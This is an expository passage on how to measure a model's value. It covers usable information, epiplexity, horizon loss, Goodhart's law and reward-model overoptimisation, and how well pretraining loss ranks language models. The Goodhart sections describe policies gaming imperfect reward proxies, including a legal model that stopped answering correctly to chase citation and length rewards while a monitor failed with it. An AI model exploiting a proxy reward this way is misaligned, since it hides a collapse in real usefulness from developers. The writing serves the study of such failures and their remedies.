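Usable information equals the ordinary mutual information between the note and the outcome if every predictor is allowed, and can be lower if only some are. In the example, the two-coin note has 1 bit of mutual information with the bet, but the limited bettor can use none of it. If someone works out whether the coins differ and adds the answer to the note, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information with the outcome cannot rise this way, because the answer follows from what the note already contained.

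Usable information is closer to value because it depends on what the user can do. But it still measures an improvement in log-loss, which may not help someone whose decision has bounded payoffs.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a limit on computation to a whole dataset. Among all models that can calculate the data's probability within a given time, it selects the one with the lowest sum of length in bits and expected log-loss on the data. That model's length is the data's epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The model's expected log-loss measures what still looks random to that observer.

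Suppose the shortest description of a million bits of text within some time limit takes a 50,000-bit model plus 600,000 bits for what the model leaves unexplained. A longer time limit may make a 120,000-bit model usable and cut the unexplained part to 480,000 bits. The total falls from 650,000 to 600,000 bits, and the epiplexity, which is the size of the model, rises from 50,000 to 120,000 bits, although the text is the same. A million fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no model predicts them better than guessing. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks the same to anyone without the time to find its seed.

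Epiplexity therefore excludes results that follow no pattern, but it still counts patterns that are irrelevant to the target tasks, such as the predictable flashing of a billboard.

### Training steps that remain

The value of a single update also depends on how much training will follow it. Developers can compare whole pretraining runs by how much compute each used, but within a run, the best next update can change as the end approaches.

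*Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) considers a classifier whose value is its expected accuracy, the average probability it gives to the correct label. Suppose this probability, s, is 0.9 on one example and 0.01 on another. Raising the log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], by a given amount takes the same amount of training for either example. The table shows how much s rises if one example receives all the remaining training.

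| Remaining rise in log-odds | Gain on the example at 0.9 | Gain on the example at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.590 |

The easier example is the better choice if the remaining rise is below 2.4, and the harder one if it is above.

Training directly on expected accuracy weights each example by s(1 − s), its immediate rate of improvement, so it favours the easier example however much training remains. Cross-entropy, as log-loss is called in classification, weights each example by 1 − s, the most that the example could gain, so it favours the harder example even when there is too little time to learn it.

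Osband's horizon loss uses the gain that is still achievable. If H is the remaining rise in log-odds and ρ = e^(−H), the loss is

−ln[ρ + (1 − ρ)s] / (1 − ρ).

When H is large, this is close to −ln s, the ordinary log-loss. As H approaches zero, it approaches 1 − s, the expected error. A network's future progress is unknown, so Osband estimates H by summing the remaining learning rates and multiplying by a constant.

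On ImageNet with a constant learning rate, a ResNet-50 network reached an expected accuracy of 4.2% when trained directly on expected accuracy, 62% with cross-entropy and 67.5% with the horizon loss. Part of the improvement over cross-entropy came from more extreme probabilities, which can raise expected accuracy without changing any predicted label. Top-choice accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points across three networks. With a learning rate that fell during training, as is common in practice, the gain was about 0.6 points.

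The advantage grew when some training labels were wrong. For ResNet-50, it was 3.3 points with 10% of labels wrong and 7.3 with 50%. Once a network has learned an image's true class, it gives the wrong label a low probability, and fitting that label would take a lot of training. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the network to fit the wrong label, while the horizon loss gives that label less weight as time runs out.

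The more accurate ResNet-50 had the worse log-loss on test images, at 1.77 nats compared with 1.467 for the network trained with cross-entropy. Osband also applied the same planning method to log-loss, which lowered the test log-loss to 1.364 but raised the expected error from 37.8% to 39.3%. Ranking these networks by log-loss would therefore reverse their ranking by expected accuracy.

The experiments support the general idea of changing the loss late in training more strongly than they support the exact formula. Osband chose the constant in H by looking at test accuracy, without a validation set, which may make the gains look larger than they are. With the constant left at 1, the horizon loss still improved expected accuracy in every ImageNet comparison. A simpler schedule, cross-entropy followed by a late switch to expected accuracy, did about as well on handwritten digits and slightly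 better on ResNet-50 with a falling learning rate.

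## Selecting hard on an imperfect measure

A score can rank ordinary candidates well but be a poor guide to the few who score highest. Exam marks usually reflect what students know, but some of the highest marks may belong to students who cheated. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the value they want. Goodhart's law is the general claim that a proxy becomes a worse guide to that value once people select hard on it.

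More data does not solve this problem, because the difference between what a proxy measures and what people want remains. Even with exact proxy scores, selecting the highest-scoring candidates would tend to favor those whose scores overstate their value.

Goodhart, an economist, made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the failures that now go by his name into four types:

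- Regressional: choosing candidates for their high scores also chooses them for the errors in those scores.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relation between proxy and value no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts to raise the proxy, and the action breaks its connection with value.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims manipulates the proxy or takes advantage of other people's reliance on it.

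The types often occur together. Regressional failure affects every proxy that is less than perfect.

### Independent errors with a normal distribution

Suppose that a proxy score is value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with a score of 4 then has an expected value of 2. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the total. In general,

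expected value = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)].

The table shows the average result of picking the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Score of the one picked | Value of the one picked | Value of the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score overstates the value by a factor of two, but harder selection keeps raising the value. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the option with the highest score is the best choice given that information.

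The correlation between score and value falls from 0.71 among all candidates to 0.30 among the top 1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because value keeps rising as the correlation falls towards zero. A weak correlation among top candidates therefore does not by itself show that selection has stopped working.

### Heavy-tailed errors

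The outcome is different when huge errors are much more common than huge values. A candidate can score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. But if value is still normal and the probability density of an error x falls only as 1/x⁴, the second is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. Almost every candidate that scores 10 then has an ordinary value and a huge error.

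A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows what heavy-tailed errors do when value has an upper limit. In a version of its example that can be solved exactly, value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for x of at least 0.1. The correlation between score and value is 0.96. For any m of 1.1 or more, candidates that score at least m have an average value of m/(2m − 1).

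| Threshold | Share of candidates that reach it | Their average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |

Selecting the top 8% works very well, but selecting the top one in 89,000 is little better than choosing at random. The scores now misrank candidates as well as overstating their value. A candidate that scores 1 is worth 0.85 on average, but one that scores 2 is worth only 0.71.

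Exponential errors lie on the boundary. If they average 0.1, the value levels off at 0.90 and stays there however high the threshold goes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result that also covers values with no upper limit. If the error is independent of value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of value, the average value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

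"Catastrophic Goodhart" means losing the whole gain from selection. Errors that are independent of value cannot make selection worse than a random choice, because a more valuable candidate needs a smaller error to reach the threshold and so is always at least as likely to reach it.

### Errors that depend on value

Independence is hard to believe in practice, because a proxy usually goes wrong in particular kinds of cases. For example, someone who judges research proposals well may still give a high score to a bad proposal written to manipulate them. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems not to hold for real reward models. Their results for independent errors still show that selection can fail without any manipulation. But their finding that light-tailed errors do no lasting damage does not extend to errors that depend on value.

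One of their examples shows how fragile it is. Value is again standard normal. Candidates with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have no error. Among candidates that score above 10, the average value is about 0.6. It would be about 2.1 if every candidate had errors of the same size. Removing the errors from the most valuable candidates lowers this average because a candidate is very unlikely to score above 10 without an error. As the threshold rises, the average approaches 1, because candidates near the top of the error-prone range need the smallest errors to pass, but it never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0.

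Dependence between value and error can also make selection harmful. In a case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, value is never negative and averages 1. For any x of at least 1, a candidate of value v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x² − 1)), so low-value candidates are much more likely to have large errors. Candidates with errors above x have an average value of 1/x², so selecting scores above 30 lowers the average value from 1 to about 0.001.

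El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the harm has no limit. Values run from 0 downwards, and very low ones are exponentially rare. Errors average zero and have the same variance at every value, but their tail is slightly heavier at lower values. The chance of an error above x falls as 1/x⁴ at a value of 0 and as 1/x^3.1 at a value of −9. Candidates near −9 are about 8,000 times rarer than those near 0, but among candidates with errors above about 22,000, those near −9 are more common, ignoring constant factors. Higher thresholds favour even lower values. Errors this large are so improbable that the example shows only that unlimited harm is possible.

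A small simulation in the same paper, closer to practice, has a recommendation algorithm that changes its users' tastes. The test that developers use to choose the algorithm's one setting underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 random settings, the test score correlated at 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. But the setting with the best test score gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting that satisfied users most.

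Two conditions cover all these cases. Compared with a random choice, selection does harm exactly when value and the chance of reaching the threshold are negatively correlated, since

average value of selected − average value of all = Cov(value, reaching the threshold) / P(reaching the threshold).

Raising the threshold a little further lowers the average exactly when the candidates at the threshold are worth more, on average, than those above it. In the table, the average starts to fall at a threshold of about 1.07.

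For jointly normal value and error, the first condition has a simple form. The expected value changes with the score at a rate of

[Var(value) + Cov(value, error)] / Var(score).

This is negative only if score and value are already negatively correlated among all candidates, so a check on ordinary candidates would reveal the problem. A proxy can pass this check and do harm later only under some other distribution.

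### Rare errors in a learned reward

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response is worthless 1.6% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 responses and 99% with 5,000.

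The low error rate still limits errors when selection is mild. Choosing the best of N responses makes any given response at most N times as likely as before, so the average error is at most N times the original average. This bound is useful at N = 16, but at N = 1,000 it no longer rules out every chosen response being wrong.

Developers limit a policy's KL divergence from the original model to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a limit cannot do this if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed.

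Suppose the original model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, so one in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A new policy produces such responses once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003 nats, because the large change in probability affects so few responses. The average value hardly changes, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 are as good as before. This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of value.

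When scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence limits how far the average score can rise. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on text written by a chat model. The larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with very high scores. Using the best one for 1% of responses would add over 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average score by only about 0.02.

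As far as the search could show, these models would therefore be safe from the heavy-tailed failure. Yet earlier experiments found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers value. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on value, though they don't rule out heavier tails in the earlier models or in text they did not search.

### The geometry of a misdirected reward

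In reinforcement learning, hard selection can also fail for a reason that involves no randomness in the scores. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The achievable frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function defines a direction in which return increases fastest.

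Suppose a maintenance robot can work for up to ten hours a day. An hour of repairs is worth 2 and an hour of painting is worth 1, but the proxy swaps these values. Training starts from an idle robot and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage of training | Hours of repairs | Hours of painting | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-hour limit reached | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
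| Highest proxy | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the robot can do more of both jobs, which raises both proxy and value. Once it has no free time, it can raise the proxy only by replacing repairs with painting, which lowers the value. This change happens because the robot has fewer moves available, while the two reward directions stay 37° apart.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and environments with random transitions. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the fall happens in real applications, but it shows that the fall can happen in examples that weren't designed to produce it.

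They also derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall. Such a method can work without knowledge of the true reward. Suppose a developer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at an angle of at most θ + φ to the true reward, so it is certain to raise value as long as θ + φ is below 90°.

The first stage of the robot's training is safe because φ = 0. When the robot starts swapping repairs for painting, φ is about 72°. Adding the 37° gives about 109°, which is over 90°, so training should stop when the robot reaches its ten-hour limit. This keeps the value at 13.3 instead of letting it fall to 10. The best policy, ten hours of repairs, would have been worth 20, but no stopping rule can reach it when training follows this proxy.

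The rule can also make a developer stop too soon. If an hour of painting were actually worth 1.5 and an hour of repairs were worth 1, continuing would raise the value from 13.3 to 15. A developer who knows only the 37° limit has to stop in either case.

### How much gain preference data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, so they could measure value as well as the proxy. As the KL divergence K from the original model increased, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K and later fell. A simple curve with this shape is

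gain = a√K − bK.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when K is 4 nats and returns to zero when K is 16. Picking the best of 147 responses gives a divergence of roughly 4 nats. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline, but the study did not find a clean formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. The learner sees M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. For any policy that uses these data,

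gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the inequality behind the mutual-information bound on the generalisation gap. For any positive t, that inequality gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and the best choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). The limit from M holds because M comparisons include at most 2M responses and give information only about those. About 2pM of them suit a given prompt, and the best of n normal rewards exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln n).

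If 1% of responses suit each prompt, the gain with 300,000 comparisons is at most 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to only 4.7. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond about 8.7 nats does not raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies whose gains grow at the same rate as the bound, which shows that the bound's growth rate is right.

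The formula levels off, while Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because the formula describes the best use of the data. The proxy in the construction is the expected true reward given the comparisons. This expectation is already adjusted for error, just as a score of 4 in the normal example becomes an estimate of 2. On average, a policy that maximises this proxy gets exactly the reward the proxy predicts. Ordinary reward models do not have this guarantee, so the formula gives a ceiling on the gain but does not predict where the decline begins.

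In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues took gold rewards from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of selection. The table compares four formulas for how this peak grows for the smallest proxy with error-free labels.

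| Peak gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

With error-free labels, √(log M) had an R² between 0.970 and 0.992 across all three proxy sizes. Aouad and colleagues also tested the two smaller proxies with noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the R² was then between 0.947 and 0.963.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range tested. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while √(log M) fitted the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy slightly better. The fits test only how the peak depends on M, not the predicted switch between a limit set by K and one set by M. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses rather than using reinforcement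 learning, and no humans judged the responses.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, but not on whether the answer was right. During training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

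| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of those with an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average on the test results stayed nearly flat, at 0.10 before training and 0.035 after. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero, so someone watching only this average would have missed the collapse.

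Many answers may be missing because they were cut off, rather than because the model learned to avoid answering. The instructions put the answer at the end of the response, which was limited to 256 tokens, and the model filled that space because longer responses earned more reward. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a test with a higher limit would settle the question. Responses with an answer were more accurate, but there were only about 35 of them, so this is weak evidence that the model kept its ability.

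The experiment used one model and one random seed, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward stayed around zero during training. The study is therefore better evidence of the harm that optimising style can do than of a good correlation breaking down under optimisation.

Sahoo and Shenk's monitoring score, designed to detect responses that only look expert, failed along with the proxy. It depended mostly on length, and after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so it could no longer separate good responses from bad. A monitor needs information that the training reward does not already use.

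### Remedies

**KL limits** work best when the reward model's errors have light tails and do not depend strongly on value. They reduce how hard training can select, but this also limits improvement. In the legal experiment, training included a KL penalty, but accuracy on 84 questions still fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training. The logged divergence at that point was 0.007, or about 1 nat per response if the logged figure is a per-token average, as is common.

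A stricter limit can stop the heavy-tailed failure. Let r be a response's new probability divided by its old one. The average error under the new policy is the average of r × error under the old one, which is at most

√(average of r² × average of error²).

For the policy that produced scores above a million, the average of r² is 100 million, even though the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. A cap on this average would exclude that policy, but it would also stop a model from learning to do rare things well. With a cap of 100, a type of response that originally had a probability of one in a million could not rise above 1%.

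Another option is to limit the scores themselves. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce errors of its own. If a trading system's reward caps gains and losses, all losses beyond the cap score the same, so the system has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

Early stopping requires some knowledge of the true reward, such as a limit on its angle from the proxy or a set of trusted human judgements. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance for general-purpose AI systems, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this, because it assumes the kind of mathematical description of the gap between proxy and true reward that Maier and colleagues say is missing. Developers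 can still measure value at intervals during training and stop when it falls. This works if the decline is gradual, the harm is reversible, and developers don't consult the same judgements so often that the model begins to fit them.

**Reward ensembles** combine several reward models. In the normal example, each point on a single proxy is worth half a point of value. Averaging four proxies with independent errors raises this to 0.8. If half of the error variance is shared by all four, it rises only to 0.62, and adding more proxies cannot raise it above 0.67. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors, such as a preference for long answers.

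Disagreement within an ensemble also shows which scores are unreliable. Suppose one response scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 2 and 2.4, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles and cautious adjustments of this kind reduced the damage from overoptimisation.

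**Fresh data** can correct errors that selection exposes. In the example with one faulty response in 1,000, ten random responses have only a 1% chance of including a faulty one. If the developer checks ten responses, each the highest-scoring of a separate 1,000, about six will be faulty. Retraining the reward model on them fixes a flaw that the original data almost never revealed, though the next round of selection may expose another.

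The formula from Aouad and colleagues does not cover this approach, because it assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. They leave data collection that adapts to earlier results for future work. The logarithmic growth in their formula is therefore not a limit on what well-chosen comparisons can achieve.

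## How well pretraining loss ranks language models

Developers usually compare language models by pretraining loss, the average log-loss per token when a model predicts text. They prefer to measure it on text kept out of training. A model with a lower loss is usually more useful. The main exceptions occur when the models were trained on different text, were adapted after pretraining, or differ greatly in size.

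### Compression and benchmark scores

Log-loss also measures compression. Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress a text, and it encodes a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The model with the lowest total log-loss on a text therefore produces the smallest file.

Loss per token can't be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. Researchers instead use bits per character, which *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) splits into the loss per token and a term for the tokeniser. A model with a loss of 2.8 bits per token and an average of four characters per token needs 0.70 bits per character. A model with a loss of 2.4 bits per token and an average of three characters per token needs 0.80, so it compresses worse despite its lower loss per token.

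Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They compared the results, in bits per character (fewer is better), with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For the general-purpose models, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points.

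An error of 3.1 points matters little when models are far apart. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a model predicted to lead another by 10 points is actually behind 1% of the time. If the predicted lead is 2 points, it is behind 32% of the time.

The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. Based on Huang and colleagues' figures, the average scores had a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. If the models' predicted scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, prediction errors of the same size would give a correlation of about −0.54.

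Compression correlates strongly with scores on a task only when the compressed text resembles the task. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, scores correlated more strongly with compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with compression of either alone.

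In mathematics, three Qwen models scored above the line. They had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit. Ranking models by how well they compress fresh text is less vulnerable to this problem. The study tested only models from 2023 and early 2024, before any fine-tuning and on short inputs, so it does not show how well loss ranks finished chat assistants.

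### Models trained on different text

The choice of test text can determine which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results for models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the two groups of models scored the same at the same loss on C4 text. When the researchers measured loss on programming languages instead, the C4 models scored much better on HellaSwag even at a worse loss.

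On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, which models appeared better depended on the text used to measure loss. The RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at the same loss on C4 text, but lower at the same loss on programming languages.

A likely reason is that training on code lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much in conversation. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly and have the same loss on web pages, but one has a loss of 1.0 on code and the other has a loss of 1.6. Ranking them by their loss on code would favour the first, although they are equally good at the task.

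### Tasks that improve irregularly

A downstream scaling law predicts scores on a task from pretraining loss, so developers can use results from small models to forecast how a large one will do. Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study improved smoothly enough for such forecasts. They sorted the others into five irregular patterns, which affect ranking in different ways.

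| Pattern | Score as loss falls | Ranking by loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises smoothly | Correct |
| Breakthrough | Barely changes, then rises steeply | Correct once scores start to rise |
| Noisy | Rises with a lot of scatter | Reliable only for large differences |
| Nonmonotonic | Rises over some ranges and falls over others | Correct over part of the range |
| Trendless | Shows no pattern | Uninformative |
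| Inverse | Falls | Backwards |

The 39% figure is therefore not the share of tasks on which loss ranks models correctly. On a breakthrough task, for instance, forecasts from small models fail, but among models past the breakthrough, those with lower loss still do better.

Details of the test also matter. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group found that scores rose and fell irregularly, while another found that they improved smoothly. The groups trained their models on some of the same text but used different model designs and numbers of answer choices.

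### Equal loss, different features

Two models can make the same predictions but differ in how easily someone can adapt them to a new task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this with artificial text whose true probabilities they knew. They trained models to fill in hidden words, rather than predict the next one, until the loss was close to the lowest possible. They then trained a simple classifier to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from each model's internal features, the numbers the model computes while making a prediction.

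| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the worst features despite having the best loss. On three kinds of artificial text, larger models' features were also 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points better than those of smaller models with nearly the same loss.

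An example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Every sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, with one bracket hidden. A model can find the hidden bracket by counting which type is missing, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods predict perfectly, but only the first produces a count that someone can reuse on strings where the brackets don't balance.

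The reusable solution is also flatter, meaning that its loss rises less when the parameters change slightly. Liu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the random noise in ordinary training moves a model towards flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the new tasks. This is another case of underspecification, but it matters only to someone who adapts the model, because models with identical predictions are equally valuable to someone who uses only the predictions. Liu and colleagues note that training a model on real large-scale text to the lowest possible loss was not yet practical, so their results apply most clearly to simplified data.

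### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Pretraining for longer usually lowers the loss, but it can make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this catastrophic overtraining and reports it in several pretrained models of different sizes and designs. Simple changes to their parameters also degraded overtrained models more. The paper's theory predicts the most damage when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining. It may then be unavoidable even if developers limit how much fine-tuning changes the model.

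Suppose an early checkpoint has a loss of 2.50 on general text, and fine-tuning raises it by 0.05, to 2.55. More pretraining lowers the loss to 2.45 but makes the parameters more sensitive, so the same fine-tuning raises it by 0.15, to 2.60. The later checkpoint is therefore worse after fine-tuning, despite its lower pretraining loss.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, longer training made the loss flatter around the models' parameters and made the models more useful. Those models had already reached their lowest loss on artificial text, which may explain the difference. Researchers don't yet know which optimisers, data and training objectives make overtraining worse, so there is no general point at which developers should stop. Chen and colleagues found that a lower loss can accompany worse coverage, so the best checkpoint also depends on how many attempts a user has.

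### Correlations across budgets and within one

A larger training budget usually improves both loss and usefulness. Comparing models across budgets can therefore show a strong correlation between the two, even if the models with lower loss are less useful at each budget, as in these made-up results for three settings at each budget.

| Budget | Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 30%, 31%, 32% |
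| Medium | 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | 50%, 51%, 52% |
| Large | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 70%, 71%, 72% |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between loss and success is −0.8, close to the ideal of −1. Within each compute budget, it is +1, so a developer who picks the lowest loss always gets the setting with the lowest success of the three. Pooling the models shows whether more compute helps, but a developer with a fixed budget needs to know which setting to choose.

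Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, found a real example in models that predict a shopper's next action. The catalogue has about 100 million possible actions, so the model does not score them all during training. It learns to pick the right action out of a sample that also contains wrong ones, called negatives. In the first stage, the negatives are the other shoppers' actions in the same training batch. The second stage adds as many as two million random negatives from the catalogue.

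The table gives rank correlations with recall, the share of cases in which the right action is among the model's top ten.

| Stage and budget | Loss | Actions to choose from when measuring recall | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Training loss | Those in the batch | −0.99 |
| Second stage, all budgets pooled | Training loss on the batch | Full catalogue | −0.65 |
| Second stage, each of the two largest budgets | Training loss on the batch | Full catalogue | +0.97 to +1.00 |
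| Second stage, each of the two largest budgets | Held-out loss on the full catalogue | Full catalogue | −1.00 |

In the first stage, held-out loss also ranked models well at each budget separately, with correlations between −0.97 and −0.99, so the overall correlation did not come from pooling budgets. Brüel Gabrielsson calls the close match between training loss and evaluation partly tautological, because both used the same kind of batch.

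In the second stage, varying the number of random negatives changed the loss that the models were trained to minimise. The model with no random negatives minimised only its loss on the batch. The others minimised the average of their batch loss and their loss on the random negatives, giving up some accuracy on the batch to do better on the whole catalogue. The backward ranking compares all the models on batch loss, which only the first was trained solely to minimise. It is therefore evidence against using batch loss, but not against using held-out loss on the task itself.

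Training on the batch alone also teaches the model to undervalue popular items. Suppose a shopper has a 10% chance of buying milk next and a 5% chance of buying a particular camera lens. Milk makes up 5% of all purchases and the lens 0.01%. Because popular items appear more often among the negatives, the model does best on the batch when it rates each item by its probability of being bought next divided by its share of all purchases. Milk gets 0.10/0.05 = 2 and the lens gets 0.05/0.0001 = 500, although milk is the likelier purchase. Random negatives from the catalogue reduce this bias.

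The pooled correlation still had the right sign because most of the pairs it compared had different budgets. The second stage had 44 combinations of budget and setting, and only 18% of the possible pairs shared a budget. Even if loss had ranked every same-budget pair wrongly and every other pair correctly, Kendall's tau would have been 0.64 in favour of loss.

Held-out loss on the full catalogue was not always reliable either. At the smallest budget, its rank correlation with recall was +0.93, so settings with lower loss tended to have lower recall. Choosing a setting by its loss would have lowered recall only slightly, because the ranking measures varied by only about 2% across settings at the smaller budgets. Each budget had only eight or nine settings, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

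### Final loss and early loss

Loss can rank finished models well but be a poor guide early in training. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small models both to answer questions about coloured grids and to draw grids from descriptions. They compared 63 runs of 900 steps, with seven ways of combining the two tasks' training signals, three data mixtures and three random seeds. They measured loss on the same examples in every run, so the training method did not change how the models were scored.

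Final loss had a rank correlation of −0.926 with the average accuracy on the two tasks. Loss a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of only −0.424 with the same final accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.62 to −0.17). Squaring the correlations shows that final loss accounted for 86% of the variation in the final ranks and early loss for 18%.

Some runs never learned to draw, and such failures can inflate a correlation because they are easy to spot. Among the 47 runs that learned to draw well, the correlation with final loss was still −0.92, but final loss ranked 7% of the pairs in the wrong order.

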